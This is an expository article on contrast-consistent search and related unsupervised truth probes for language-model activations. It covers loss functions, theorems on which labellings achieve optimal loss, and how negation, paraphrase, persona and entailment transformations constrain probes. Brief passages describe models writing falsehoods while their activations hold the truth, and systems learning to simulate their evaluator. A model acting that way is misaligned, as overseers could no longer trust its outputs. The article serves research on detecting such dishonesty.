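# Choosing the transformations a consistency-based truth probe should respect

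## What a consistency-based truth probe is

A consistency-based truth probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations and scores statements as true or false. Researchers train it without true-or-false labels, using rules that hold whatever the facts are: if a statement is true, its negation is false, and rewording a statement doesn't change whether it is true. The best-known method is contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). CCS is meant to recover information about the right answer from the model's activations, even when the model's written output is wrong.

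### Activations and linear probes

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and each token it computes a vector of numbers, commonly a few thousand of them. This vector is an activation; call it φ. A probe is a classifier that takes φ as its input while the model itself stays fixed. A linear probe gives every number in the vector a weight, sums the weighted numbers and adds a constant:

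s = θ·φ + b

The weights θ define a direction in activation space, and the score s increases the further an activation lies along it. A truth direction is one that separates true statements from false ones.

Finding one is routine with labels. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes how, in 2024, Bürger and colleagues ran true and false statements through Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, and trained a linear classifier on the activations, using the truth of each statement as the label. After some preprocessing, the classifier reached 94% accuracy on test statements from the activations of layer 12. Studies of this kind usually read the activation at the last token. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) explains that in a model that processes text from left to right, only the last position can combine information from the whole input.

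A linear probe can be highly accurate even when the property it finds accounts for little of the variation in a network's features. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) examines this in simulations and vision models. In the simulation, a linear probe recovered the hidden variables almost perfectly from an untrained network with random weights once the network was about a hundred units wide. Yet in wide networks those variables accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in the features. A probe trained with labels can find a property that accounts for very little of the variation because the labels identify it, but a method without labels has much less information to find it with.

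### Why do without labels

Human labels are sometimes wrong, and training on them passes the errors to the model. Burns and colleagues noted that a model trained to imitate human text may repeat common misconceptions, and that a model trained on human ratings may produce errors that the raters cannot detect. Questions that nobody can check have no trustworthy labels. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, expect these problems to grow as people apply models to more complex work.

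A system trained on flawless labels may still not learn to predict the truth. Suppose an engineer labels snippets of code as correct or incorrect and gets every one right. A system trained on these labels might learn to predict whether code is correct, but it might equally learn to predict what the engineer would say. These predictions differ only on code whose bugs are too subtle for the engineer to find. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a theorem based on this example in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. If a training method doesn't favor any one of the systems that do equally well in training, it may produce one that simulates the evaluator, even if the evaluator made no mistakes during training. If the evaluator does make mistakes, and they follow a learnable pattern, every fully capable system ends up simulating the evaluator.

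Their theorem covers training that depends only on a system's behaviour, which is one reason to look at activations instead. But a probe trained on labels has the same ambiguity. If truth and human opinion agree on all the training statements, the probe may learn "people would call this true". In *CCS-Lib*, a software package for this kind of probing, Laurito, Belrose and colleagues (2025) give this reason for avoiding human labels, since they want to distinguish a model's knowledge from its representation of human beliefs. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, add that probing without labels does not require assuming that the model and the human annotators agree about what is true.

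Friedl and colleagues distinguish truthfulness, which is giving the true answer, from honesty, which is giving the answer one thinks most probable. A probe for a model's own judgement aims to find the honest answer, which can be wrong. Experimenters still score these probes against known answers, because those are all they have. Every accuracy figure for a probe trained without labels therefore comes from questions that do have labels, and Canavan and colleagues warn that a failure on questions without them could go unnoticed.

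### From a question to two probabilities

Take the question "Are cats mammals?" CCS does not use the model's answer to it. The experimenter writes out both answers:

- x⁺: "Are cats mammals? Yes"
- x⁻: "Are cats mammals? No"

The two texts form a contrast pair. One is true and the other false, but training doesn't use labels for which is which. For other tasks the final words may be "positive" and "negative", or any two mutually exclusive answers. The experimenter runs both texts through the model and records the last-token activations, φ⁺ and φ⁻. Burns and colleagues took them from the last layer by default, though the middle layers worked better in two of their six models.

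The activations in a pair differ in two obvious respects. One text is true and the other false, but one also ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and a probe could satisfy every consistency rule by detecting the final word. To prevent this, CCS computes the mean activation μ⁺ over all the "Yes" texts and the mean μ⁻ over all the "No" texts, and subtracts each from its own group:

z⁺ = φ⁺ − μ⁺ and z⁻ = φ⁻ − μ⁻

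Suppose that, along a certain direction, an ending in "Yes" adds 5 and an ending in "No" subtracts 5, while truth adds 1 and falsity subtracts 1. The cats-and-mammals pair then has values 6 and −6. A second pair, for "Are cats reptiles?", has values 4 and −4, because "Yes" is false there. A probe along this direction would answer "yes" to both questions. Subtracting the group means, 5 for "Yes" and −5 for "No", leaves the first pair at 1 and −1 and the second at −1 and 1, so the remaining values depend only on truth.

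The subtraction works only if the correct answer is "yes" for some questions and "no" for others. If it were "yes" for every question, all the "Yes" texts would be at 6, and subtracting their mean, also 6, would remove the effect of truth along with that of the final word. Burns and colleagues avoided this by balancing their datasets. Canavan and colleagues deliberately unbalanced theirs, using solutions to school mathematics problems and the model Llama 3.1 8B. As expected, CCS did significantly worse when all the training solutions were correct than with a balanced set. When all of them were incorrect, it did as well or better, which does not follow from this reasoning and which they called surprising.

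The probe then turns each centred activation into a number between 0 and 1 by applying the sigmoid function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) to the linear score:

p⁺ = σ(θ·z⁺ + b) and p⁻ = σ(θ·z⁻ + b)

p⁺ is meant to be the probability that "Are cats mammals? Yes" is true, and p⁻ the probability that "Are cats mammals? No" is true.

### The loss

Training chooses θ and b to minimise a loss with two terms. The consistency loss expresses the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation sum to one:

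consistency = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)²

Taken alone, this term has a useless solution, since a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything satisfies it perfectly. The confidence loss counts against that solution:

confidence = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

It is small when at least one of the two probabilities is near zero. It too would fail alone, because outputting 0 for everything makes it vanish. CCS adds the two terms and averages the sum over all the contrast pairs. For single pairs the arithmetic comes out like this:

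| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency | Confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Giving both answers a 0.9 probability of being true produces a loss of 1.45, while giving both a 0.1 probability produces a loss of 0.65, although the two pairs are equally inconsistent. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) saw no motivation for this bias toward low probabilities. They used a symmetric confidence loss, which squares the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. With this version, both pairs have a total loss of 0.65.

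The confidence loss does more than rule out the answer 0.5. Schouten and Bloem removed each term in turn on five datasets, using activations from Llama-2-7b. The full loss gave average accuracies between 87% and 100%. With the confidence loss alone, accuracy stayed between 81% and 100%, but with the consistency loss alone it fell to between 60% and 70%. On these datasets, then, the consistency loss mattered less than the confidence loss, even though it is the term that carries the logic of negation. Ruling out the 0.5 solution by other means did not restore the accuracy lost by removing the confidence loss. They explain this by arguing that the confidence loss pulls the probe towards directions along which the activations vary a lot.

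After training, p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ are two estimates of the same thing, the probability that the answer is "yes". CCS averages them:

p̃ = ½ (p⁺ + 1 − p⁻)

The average p̃ is 0.9 for the pair (0.9, 0.1) and 0.5 for (0.9, 0.9), which favors neither answer. The probe predicts one answer if p̃ exceeds 0.5 and the other if it does not. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (Fry, Fallows and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that this rule can be simplified. The average exceeds 0.5 exactly when p⁺ is larger than p⁻, which is equivalent to θ·(z⁺ − z⁻) > 0 because the sigmoid is always increasing. The constant b cancels, so for a given θ the prediction depends only on the difference within the pair.

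They also advised against reading the probe's outputs as probabilities. On a set of yes-no reading questions, a probe on one part of the model UnifiedQA gave outputs that looked much more confident than those from a probe on another part. Its accuracy was 52%, compared with 98% for the other probe.

### Contrast-pair PCA and the missing sign

If only differences matter, a method can work with them directly. Burns and colleagues proposed one called "contrastive representation clustering, top principal component", or contrast-pair PCA for short. It uses the same pairs and the same subtraction of means as the first method, then computes d = z⁺ − z⁻ for each pair. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction w of length one along which these differences vary most, meaning the w that maximizes the average of (w·d)². The method sorts the questions by whether w·d is above or below zero.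 In the invented example the two differences are 2 and −2, so the questions fall on opposite sides. The method uses no probabilities or consistency loss, and negation enters only through how the pairs are constructed.

Neither method identifies which side is "true". In the table of losses, (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) have the same loss, so CCS does not favor a probe that gives high scores to truths over one that gives high scores to falsehoods. With PCA, w and −w capture the same variance. In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues computed test accuracy under both readings and kept the better one. They noted that conjunctions could in principle determine the sign without labels.

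This choice of the better reading is a small amount of supervision, one bit for each probe and test set, but it can raise the reported accuracy a lot. Fry and colleagues included probes with random weights in their comparison, and these averaged 63.9% over five datasets. Without the choice they would average 50%, because a random direction is as likely to point towards truth as away from it. The fair baseline for an unlabelled probe is therefore well above 50%. On the same data, CCS reached 71.1%, contrast-pair PCA 73.1% and a supervised probe 86.7%.

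### The original results

In 2022 Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six language models and ten datasets covering sentiment, news topics, story endings, reading questions and everyday reasoning. They drew 1,000 examples from most of the datasets, trained on 60% of them and tested on the rest, and averaged the results over about nine prompt wordings per dataset. They trained each probe ten times from random starting points and kept the run with the lowest loss, a choice that needs no labels.

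The main comparison was with calibrated zero-shot answering, which picks the answer the model assigns the higher probability, after shifting the threshold so that each answer is chosen half the time. Logistic regression, trained with labels on the same activations, served as a ceiling. The table gives the accuracies in per cent.

| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Contrast-pair PCA | Logistic regression with labels |
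|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 65.7 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 77.0 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 60.8 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 68.3 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 78.8 | 89.8 |
| T0 | 90.5 | 77.6 | 65.3 | 90.5 |
| Mean without T0 | 67.2 | 71.2 | 70.1 | 83.7 |

The means leave out T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. CCS beat the models' own zero-shot answers by four points on average, but much of that lead comes from T5, and without that model the lead is less than two points. Contrast-pair PCA came within about a point of CCS. Both methods fell short of the labelled ceiling, CCS by 12.5 points, so the activations held a good deal of information that CCS did not extract.

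Burns and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to the original purpose, starting the prompt with a series of absurdly wrong answers to try to make the models keep answering wrongly. This barely affected most models, but UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on its activations rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This looks like a model writing falsehoods while its activations still carry the truth. However, they cautioned that a series of correct answers had much the same effect, so the prefix may have confused the model just by being unusual.

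Later work on newer models suggests that the average accuracy is less informative than how much accuracy varies. Schouten and Bloem trained probes on Llama-2-7b from 30 random starting points on each of nine datasets. Using the activation at the answer word, CCS averaged 99% or more on number comparisons, Spanish-English translations and city locations, but 59% on a cause-and-effect dataset and 54% on a textual entailment dataset. In 2026, Canavan and colleagues, working with Llama 3.1, found no technique that worked reliably without labels when the data contained a feature more prominent than truth.

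### Five kinds of transformation

Burns and colleagues argued that CCS should find truth in particular because truth has consistency properties "that few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy". But Farquhar and colleagues have since proved that a probe for any yes-or-no property of the questions can reach the optimal loss. One response is to require the probe to respect more transformations of a text with known effects on its truth, of which the literature offers five.

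Negation turns "Cats are mammals" into "Cats are not mammals", and the probe's probabilities for the two statements should sum to one. Appending "Yes" and "No" to a question creates the same kind of pair. A paraphrase, such as "Every cat is a mammal", should not change the probability. Neither should a change of prompt template, the fixed wording around each item, as in "True or false: cats are mammals."

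A persona transformation adds a character's opinion, as in "Alice thinks that cats are not mammals. Are cats mammals? Yes." Alice's opinion doesn't change whether cats are mammals, so a truth probe should ignore it. Finally, logical entailment links several statements. For example, "Cats are mammals and salmon are birds" is false because salmon are not birds, and its probability can't exceed that of either half.

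Of these five, the CCS loss uses only negation. Burns and colleagues trained on many prompt templates at once, but no term in their loss compares a probe's outputs across templates. A later method, VINC, which Laurito and colleagues include in their package, also uses paraphrase. It extends contrast-pair PCA with a term that favours directions along which rewordings of a statement stay close together.

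## What makes a transformation useful for finding truth

### Sameness, reversal and inequality

Each of the five transformations constrains a truth probe's outputs on related texts. If T(x) paraphrases the statement x, then p(T(x)) must equal p(x). The same is true if T changes the prompt template or a persona's opinion. Negation requires p(not x) = 1 − p(x). Entailment requires only an inequality. If A entails B, then p(A) ≤ p(B), so a conjunction must not receive a higher output than either of its halves.

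A truth probe's score should stay the same when a sentence is paraphrased and reverse when it is negated. Only the first is invariance in the strict sense. A feature that neither transformation changes will pass the paraphrase test but fail the negation test. For example, a probe that detects whether a sentence is about animals gives "Cats are mammals" and "Every cat is a mammal" the same score, as a truth probe should. Testing it on more paraphrases would not reveal the problem, but testing it on "Cats are not mammals" would, because it gives that sentence the same score too.

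The rules also differ in whether they can detect a probe that has true and false swapped. Replacing every output p with 1 − p preserves sameness and reversal but reverses the inequality. Burns and colleagues proposed using conjunctions to identify which of a probe's two groups is the true one. If a probe puts two statements in opposite groups, one of them is true and the other false. Their conjunction is then false, so the group it falls into is the false one. This works only if the model can evaluate conjunctions.

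### Three conditions

A transformation is useful for finding truth if it has a known effect on a statement's truth, it changes the rival feature independently of truth, and the model evaluates the truth of both the original and transformed statements. Familiar transformations can fail each of these conditions.

Inserting "not" doesn't always flip a statement's truth value. "Some birds can fly" and "Some birds cannot fly" are both true, so training a probe to give them opposite scores teaches it something other than truth. Statements with no clear truth value, such as "France is hexagonal", cause similar trouble. Levinstein and Herrmann give this example in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) and point out that nobody can label such sentences with confidence, which restricts probes trained on labels. Probes trained without labels avoid that restriction, but the negation rule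 still assumes that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true.

Inserting "not" can also fail to separate truth from polarity (whether a sentence is affirmative or negated). If every statement in the data starts out affirmative, the edit reverses both, so a probe for either one satisfies the reversal rule. When Levinstein and Herrmann trained CCS probes on simple statements and their negations using LLaMA 30b, the probes reached a low loss, usually by detecting which sentences contained a negation, but their accuracy was only 50% to 57%. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) avoids this problem by using minimal pairs of affirmative sentences, in which swapping one content word makes a true sentence false. Subtracting one activation from the other then cancels the topic and wording that the two sentences share, without introducing a difference in polarity.

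Translation into a language the model handles poorly fails in a different way, even though it preserves truth and changes almost every surface feature. If the model can't evaluate whether the translated sentence is true, its activations there carry little information about truth. Forcing the probe to agree across the two versions then pushes it towards whatever they still share, such as a proper name. Burns and colleagues listed among the limitations of CCS that the model must be able to evaluate the truth of an input and must actually do so while processing the text. They did not know exactly when either condition holds.

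Experimenters can check part of this. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* measures a "know-rate", the share of facts that a model completes correctly when it continues a text freely. This is a lower bound on what the model knows, since it may know a fact and still continue with something else in the eight tokens allowed. A high know-rate for one wording doesn't guarantee that the model can handle another, or that it evaluates a statement it is only reading.

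### Which features survive which transformation

The table applies the rules to truth and five rival features, each treated as a yes-or-no score. A feature survives if a probe that tracked it perfectly would obey the rule. The entries assume that the paraphrases vary in length and sometimes add or remove a "not", that a new template changes only the words around the statement, and that the persona transformation reverses the opinion the prompt attributes to Alice. The entailment column uses conjunctions.

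| Feature of the statement | Negation | Paraphrase | Template | Persona | Entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is true | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Length: it is short | Fails | Fails | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Presence of "not": it has none | Survives | Fails | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Topic: it is only about animals | Fails | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives |
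| Sentiment: it is wholly positive | Depends | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Stated opinion: Alice agrees with it | Survives | Survives | Survives | Fails | Survives |

Negation changes the sentiment of some statements, such as "The film is good", but not of neutral ones like "The meeting is on Tuesday". A probe that tracks Alice's opinion can still satisfy the negation constraint, because someone who agrees that cats are mammals disagrees that they are not.

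Conjunctions don't rule out any of the rival features. A conjunction is short only if both halves are short, and it lacks a "not" only if both halves lack one, so these features obey the same inequality as truth. "Is long" would violate it, but a method without labels can find "is short" instead. Changing the template doesn't rule out any of the five rivals either, because they are all properties of the statement or of Alice. It helps rule out features of the surrounding text, such as the last word of the prompt.

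Negation, paraphrase and persona changes together eliminate every rival in the table except the sentiment of opinionated statements. But a probe can also combine features. Levinstein and Herrmann give the example "true and commonly believed". For any property P of a statement x,

Pr(x and P(x)) + Pr(not x, or not P(x)) = 1

and they conclude that coherence cannot separate truth from such combinations. The equation is correct, but a probe that tracks the combination does not automatically obey the negation rule. Consider a true fact that few people know. It is not "true and commonly believed", and neither is its negation, so the probe would output 0 for both. To satisfy the rule it would have to score the affirmative text by one criterion and the negated text by the opposite one. ("Most people believe this" needs no such switch, provided that most people have a view.) The CCS loss permits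 the switch, and with it a probe can follow any labelling at all.

### Two theorems about the CCS loss

The first theorem of Farquhar and colleagues states that every yes-or-no labelling of the questions corresponds to a probe with zero CCS loss. Let h be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question q. The rule might be whether the correct answer is "yes", whether the question is about animals, or the result of a coin toss. Define a probe on the contrast pair for q by

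p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q)

The consistency loss is then

(p(x⁺) + p(x⁻) − 1)² = (h(q) + 1 − h(q) − 1)² = 0

Because h(q) is either 0 or 1, one of the two outputs is always 0, so the confidence loss is

min(h(q), 1 − h(q))² = 0

Both terms are squares and can't be negative, so no probe does better. The averaged prediction is

p̃(q) = ½ (h(q) + 1 − (1 − h(q))) = h(q)

and the probe's answers reproduce the labelling exactly. This completes the proof.

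The proof doesn't depend on what the questions mean. If h marks questions about animals, the probe scores the "Yes" text high and the "No" text low for those questions and does the opposite for all others. A probe that ends in a sigmoid never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so in practice its loss would be close to zero but not exactly zero.

Trained probes are rarely perfect, and the second theorem covers imperfect ones. It shows that for any probe, whatever its loss, and any labelling, there is another probe that has the same loss and gives the answers in that labelling. The new probe copies the original's outputs wherever the original already gives the desired answer, and elsewhere replaces p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻.

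Suppose a probe outputs 0.8 for "Are cats mammals? Yes" and 0.3 for "Are cats mammals? No". The outputs exceed a total of 1 by 0.1, so the consistency loss is 0.01. The symmetric confidence loss, which the theorem assumes, is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04. The total is 0.05 and the averaged prediction is 0.75, meaning "yes". After the replacement the outputs are 0.2 and 0.7. They fall short of 1 by 0.1, and the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, so the total is again 0.05. The averaged prediction is now 0.25, meaning "no". The same replacement can be made for any set of questions, so the loss gives no reason to prefer the original answers to the altered ones. (An averaged prediction of exactly 0.5 is an exception, since the replacement leaves it at 0.5.)

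### Counting what the other transformations remove

Both theorems concern negation alone. A natural response is to add more rules, and we can count how many labellings remain after each one. Suppose each of n questions is written in k wordings, and each wording has an affirmative and a negated version. A probe could label these 2nk texts as true or false in 2^(2nk) ways. Negation consistency fixes the label of each negated text once its partner has one, leaving 2^(nk) labellings. Paraphrase invariance then requires all k wordings of a question to agree, leaving 2^n.

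| | 3 questions, 2 wordings | 100 questions, 5 wordings |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 4,096 | 2^1000 |
| Negation consistency | 64 | 2^500 |
| Negation consistency and paraphrase invariance | 8 | 2^100 (about 10^30) |

The reduction is useful because it removes labellings that depend on incidental features of wording, such as sentence length, and always keeps the true labelling. But 2^n labellings remain however many wordings, templates and personas the experimenter adds, because these rules only relate versions of the same question, not the answers to different questions.

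If A entails B, then A cannot be true while B is false, which leaves three of the four possible labellings of the pair. But if the statements are logically independent, entailment rules out none of the four, even when every conjunction is included. Someone can believe that cats are not mammals and that salmon are birds, and consistently assign a truth value to every combination of those two claims. Levinstein and Herrmann argue similarly that even checking all the standard axioms of probability would not come close to isolating truth, since a coherent set of mistaken beliefs also satisfies those axioms.

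### The reply that probes are linear

The theorems prove that these probes exist as functions, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training would find them, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. A labelling made by tossing a coin for each question need not correspond to any direction in activation space. Burns and colleagues' claim was about the features that a language model contains, so counting all conceivable labellings does not refute it.

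How much linearity excludes depends on the amount of data. Suppose there are n questions and the experimenter has subtracted the group means, so that the "Yes" activations sum to zero and so do the "No" activations. If the 2n activations are otherwise linearly independent, which requires at least 2n − 2 dimensions, a linear probe can fit every labelling that uses both answers. To see this, choose a number c for each question, positive where the label is 1 and negative where it is 0, so that all the numbers sum to zero. Linear independence guarantees a direction θ with

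θ·z⁺ = c and θ·z⁻ = −c

for every question. With the constant b set to 0, p⁺ and p⁻ then sum to exactly one, and making θ longer pushes the confidence loss as close to zero as desired. For Llama-2-7b, whose activations have 4,096 dimensions, this allows up to 2,049 questions. As Schouten and Bloem observe, probing datasets can easily contain fewer samples than the activations have dimensions.

However, a probe fitted to coin tosses will fail on new questions because there is no pattern to carry over. When there are many more questions than dimensions, a linear probe cannot even fit most such labellings. Requiring a linear probe and testing it on new questions therefore rules out nearly all of the 2^n labellings. The remaining labellings correspond to features that the model represents in a form a linear probe can read.

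The form of the consistency rule limits which features a probe can track. Without a constant, a linear probe satisfies negation consistency on a pair exactly when θ·(z⁺ + z⁻) = 0. Suppose that being about animals adds 3 to the score of both texts in a pair. The topic then adds 6 to a sum that the rule requires to be 0, so the probe breaks the rule. To obey the rule while tracking the topic, the probe needs a direction along which being about animals adds 3 to the score of the "Yes" text and subtracts 3 from the score of the "No" text. The model must therefore represent a combination of the topic and the final word, and subtracting the group means does not remove such a combination.

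Commenters on an Alignment Forum post by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues about their paper discussed whether models represent such combinations. The paper's linear probes had learned to detect a random word added to both texts of a pair, and one reader did not understand how such a probe could have a low loss. The reply was that the probe had learned to detect the combination of the random word and the answer word. One commenter suggested that a model might store this combination because, when two features and their combination each have their own direction, a weighted sum can compute any yes-or-no function of the two features.

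Suitable rivals also occur without being planted. Schouten and Bloem examined the cause-and-effect dataset on which CCS had done badly, and ranked directions by how strongly the two texts of a pair contrasted along them. The top direction followed sentiment, separating "His guests went hungry" from "His guests were gracious", because the two answers to a question often differed in tone as well as correctness. The second direction predicted the correct answer 70% of the time, slightly better than the best of 30 CCS runs.

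So the reply answers only the most extreme reading of the theorems, that a probe is as likely to learn coin tosses as truth. It doesn't establish that a probe will learn truth. In their post, Farquhar and colleagues argue that the burden of proof is on those who claim that linear probes discover knowledge, since nobody has given a theoretical reason why they should discover only knowledge. Which feature a probe learns depends on the prompt, the model and the training procedure.

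### What a sameness rule isolates

A general result about sameness rules comes from computer vision. A common way to train an image network without labels is to alter each picture, for example by cropping it or distorting its colours, and train the network to represent the original and the altered copy alike. According to *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021), this training can recover exactly the part of the picture that the alterations leave unchanged.

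They assume that hidden variables of two kinds determine each picture x. The content c never changes under the alterations, while the style s may. A function f turns the variables into a picture, so the original is x = f(c, s) and the altered copy is x̃ = f(c, s̃). Training looks for a function g that minimises

E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x))

The first term is the average squared distance between the two representations. H is the entropy of the representation, which is higher when its values are more spread out. Without the entropy term, a g that gave every picture the same output would be a perfect solution, just as an output of 0.5 is for the consistency loss. By the theorem, any smooth g that minimises the whole expression is an invertible function of c, so its output keeps all the information about content and is related to style only through content.

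The first term reaches its minimum only if g depends on content alone, because if g depended on style, some alterations with non-zero probability would change its output. Among the functions that depend on content alone, the entropy term selects those that preserve all of that content.

The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The function f is smooth and invertible, and so is its inverse.
- The hidden variables are continuous, and almost every combination of their values is possible.
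- Every style variable has some chance of changing, and the variables that change together can move to any nearby combination of values.
- The representation has as many dimensions as the content.
- Training reaches the best possible solution with unlimited data.

Content and style may be correlated, and content may even influence style.

An experiment by von Kügelgen and colleagues, using computer-generated pictures of seven kinds of object, illustrates how the choice of alterations determines what a network learns. None of the alterations changed the kind of object, so it always counted as content. When the researchers used only small crops, a classifier using the network's representation identified the object with a score of 0.14, about the same as guessing, while background colour scored 1.00. Distorting only the colours gave 0.42 for the object. With both alterations, the object scored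 1.00 and background colour 0.02. Cropping alone left background colour, an easier feature to learn, unchanged, and the network learned the object reliably only when colour varied too.

For a truth probe, the alterations are rewordings and new templates. They leave truth unchanged, along with the topic, the sentiment and Alice's opinion, so all of these belong to the content. The theorem guarantees that the content can be recovered as a whole, up to an invertible function, but it doesn't identify which part is truth. A probe also can't hold all of the content, because it outputs a single number. In tests with artificial data, von Kügelgen and colleagues found that a representation with fewer dimensions than the content learned a mixture of the content variables.

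The theorem's assumptions fit language less well than images. It requires continuous variables, but truth is a yes-or-no variable. It also allows g to be any smooth function, while most truth probes are linear. Paraphrases tend to change several things together, such as length and formality, which may violate the assumption about how style varies. Von Kügelgen and colleagues raise the same concern about image alterations. The theorem can therefore guide the choice of transformations for text, but it can't guarantee the result.

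It also covers only what a transformation leaves unchanged. Adding negation excludes parts of the content that don't reverse with truth, such as the topic, at least for a probe that cannot combine them with polarity. Varying Alice's stated opinion moves that opinion from content to style. What most people believe about cats is harder to separate from truth, because no edit to a sentence changes it and it usually reverses when the sentence is negated. Separating the two requires questions that most people get wrong, and choosing those requires knowing the answers.

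## Negation pairs

Experimenters build negation pairs by swapping the answer label after a question, inserting "not" into a statement, or replacing a word in the statement with an antonym or a rival answer. Each edit changes something besides truth. A pair is contradictory if exactly one of its two texts is true, and not all pairs built in these ways are contradictory.

### What each edit changes

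Swapping the label turns "Is Madrid the capital of Spain? Yes" into "Is Madrid the capital of Spain? No". Only the final word differs, so the question's topic, length and grammar cannot distinguish the two texts. Mean subtraction has to remove the effect of the final word itself.

Inserting "not" turns "Madrid is the capital of Spain." into "Madrid is not the capital of Spain." Both texts end in the same full stop, so the last token no longer distinguishes them. But the polarity changes, the sentence gets longer, and it may become odd to write. For example, people rarely have a reason to state that Paris is not in Australia, even though it is true.

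Replacing "Madrid" with a rival answer gives "Lisbon is the capital of Spain." Both sentences are affirmative and equally long. However, "Madrid" occurs near "Spain" much more often than "Lisbon" does in ordinary text, so a probe could score how strongly the words are associated instead of whether the sentence is true. Swapping antonyms such as "good" and "bad" often changes the sentiment as well.

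### Pairs that are not contradictory

The CCS rule p⁺ + p⁻ = 1 is correct only for contradictory pairs. If two statements can both be false but can't both be true, the rule should be p⁺ + p⁻ ≤ 1. If they can both be true but can't both be false, it should be p⁺ + p⁻ ≥ 1. The table gives examples of pairs that look like negations, with a strict negation of each statement.

| Statement | Apparent opposite | What goes wrong | Strict negation |
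|---|---|---|---|
| All birds can fly | No birds can fly | Both are false | Not all birds can fly |
| Some birds can fly | Some birds cannot fly | Both are true | No birds can fly |
| Ana is tall | Ana is short | Both are false if Ana is of average height | Ana is not tall |
| Ana has stopped smoking | Ana has not stopped smoking | Neither seems right if Ana never smoked | It is not the case that Ana has stopped smoking |
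| Sydney is the capital of Australia | Melbourne is the capital of Australia | Both are false | Sydney is not the capital of Australia |

Vague words cause trouble even when the negation is strict. If Ana is a borderline case, a probability of 0.5 for both "Ana is tall" and "Ana is not tall" seems reasonable and satisfies the consistency rule, but the confidence loss penalizes it. Levinstein and Herrmann pointed out in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that, however certain the model is, a probe with outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 can always lower its loss by moving to 0.99 and 0.01, which here reduces the loss from 0.16 to 0.0001. They concluded that CCS can at best recover which statements a model treats as true, not how probable it takes them to be.

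A false presupposition is harder to repair. "Has Ana stopped smoking?" suggests that she used to smoke, and so do both "Yes" and "No" as answers, which means swapping the label can't help if she never did. Starting the sentence with "It is not the case that" makes it easier to read the negation as covering the presupposition too, but it adds six words that the other sentence in the pair lacks.

Questions with more than two answers can make CCS prefer a useless probe to a perfect one. Suppose a question has k possible answers, of which one is correct, and the experimenter draws two of them at random to form a pair. The chance that neither is correct is (k − 2)/k. For such a pair a perfect truth probe outputs 0 twice, so its loss is

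(0 + 0 − 1)² + min(0, 0)² = 1

Its loss on all other pairs is 0, so its average loss is (k − 2)/k, or 0.33 with three possible answers and 0.5 with four. A probe that outputs 0.5 for everything has a loss of only 0.25.

One remedy is to include the correct answer in every pair. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* when they tested probes on multiple-choice questions, but it requires labels. Another remedy is to ask about each option separately, as in "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?", and append "Yes" and "No" to form a contradictory pair. With four options, though, "No" is correct for three of them, so the answers lack the balance assumed in mean subtraction.

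A third remedy is to state the possibilities in the text. In *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, Imel and Qi (2026) described a sealed box that contains exactly one token, either red or blue. "The token is red" and "The token is blue" then contradict each other without any "not". This remedy suits invented situations better than general knowledge, where the list of possible answers is usually open-ended.

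### Two truth directions

A strictly contradictory pair does not guarantee a good probe, because part of a model's representation of truth reverses when "not" appears. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, found this with simple statements on six topics, such as "The city of Bhopal is in India", and their negations. They approximated the activation a of each statement by

a ≈ μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

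Here τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector μ is the mean activation for the topic, computed separately for affirmative and negated statements, so it includes whatever "not" adds to every negated statement. The vector t_G is the general truth direction, which points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. The vector t_P is the polarity-sensitive truth direction, along which true statements score higher than false ones if they are affirmative and lower if they are negated.

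The product τp is +1 exactly when the statement would be true with any "not" removed. "Madrid is the capital of Spain" and "Madrid is not the capital of Spain" therefore have the same value along t_P, though the first is true and the second false. The next table gives τ and τp for each kind of statement.

| | Affirmative | Negated |
|---|---|---|
| True | "Madrid is the capital of Spain": +1, +1 | "Lisbon is not the capital of Spain": +1, −1 |
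| False | "Lisbon is the capital of Spain": −1, −1 | "Madrid is not the capital of Spain": −1, +1 |

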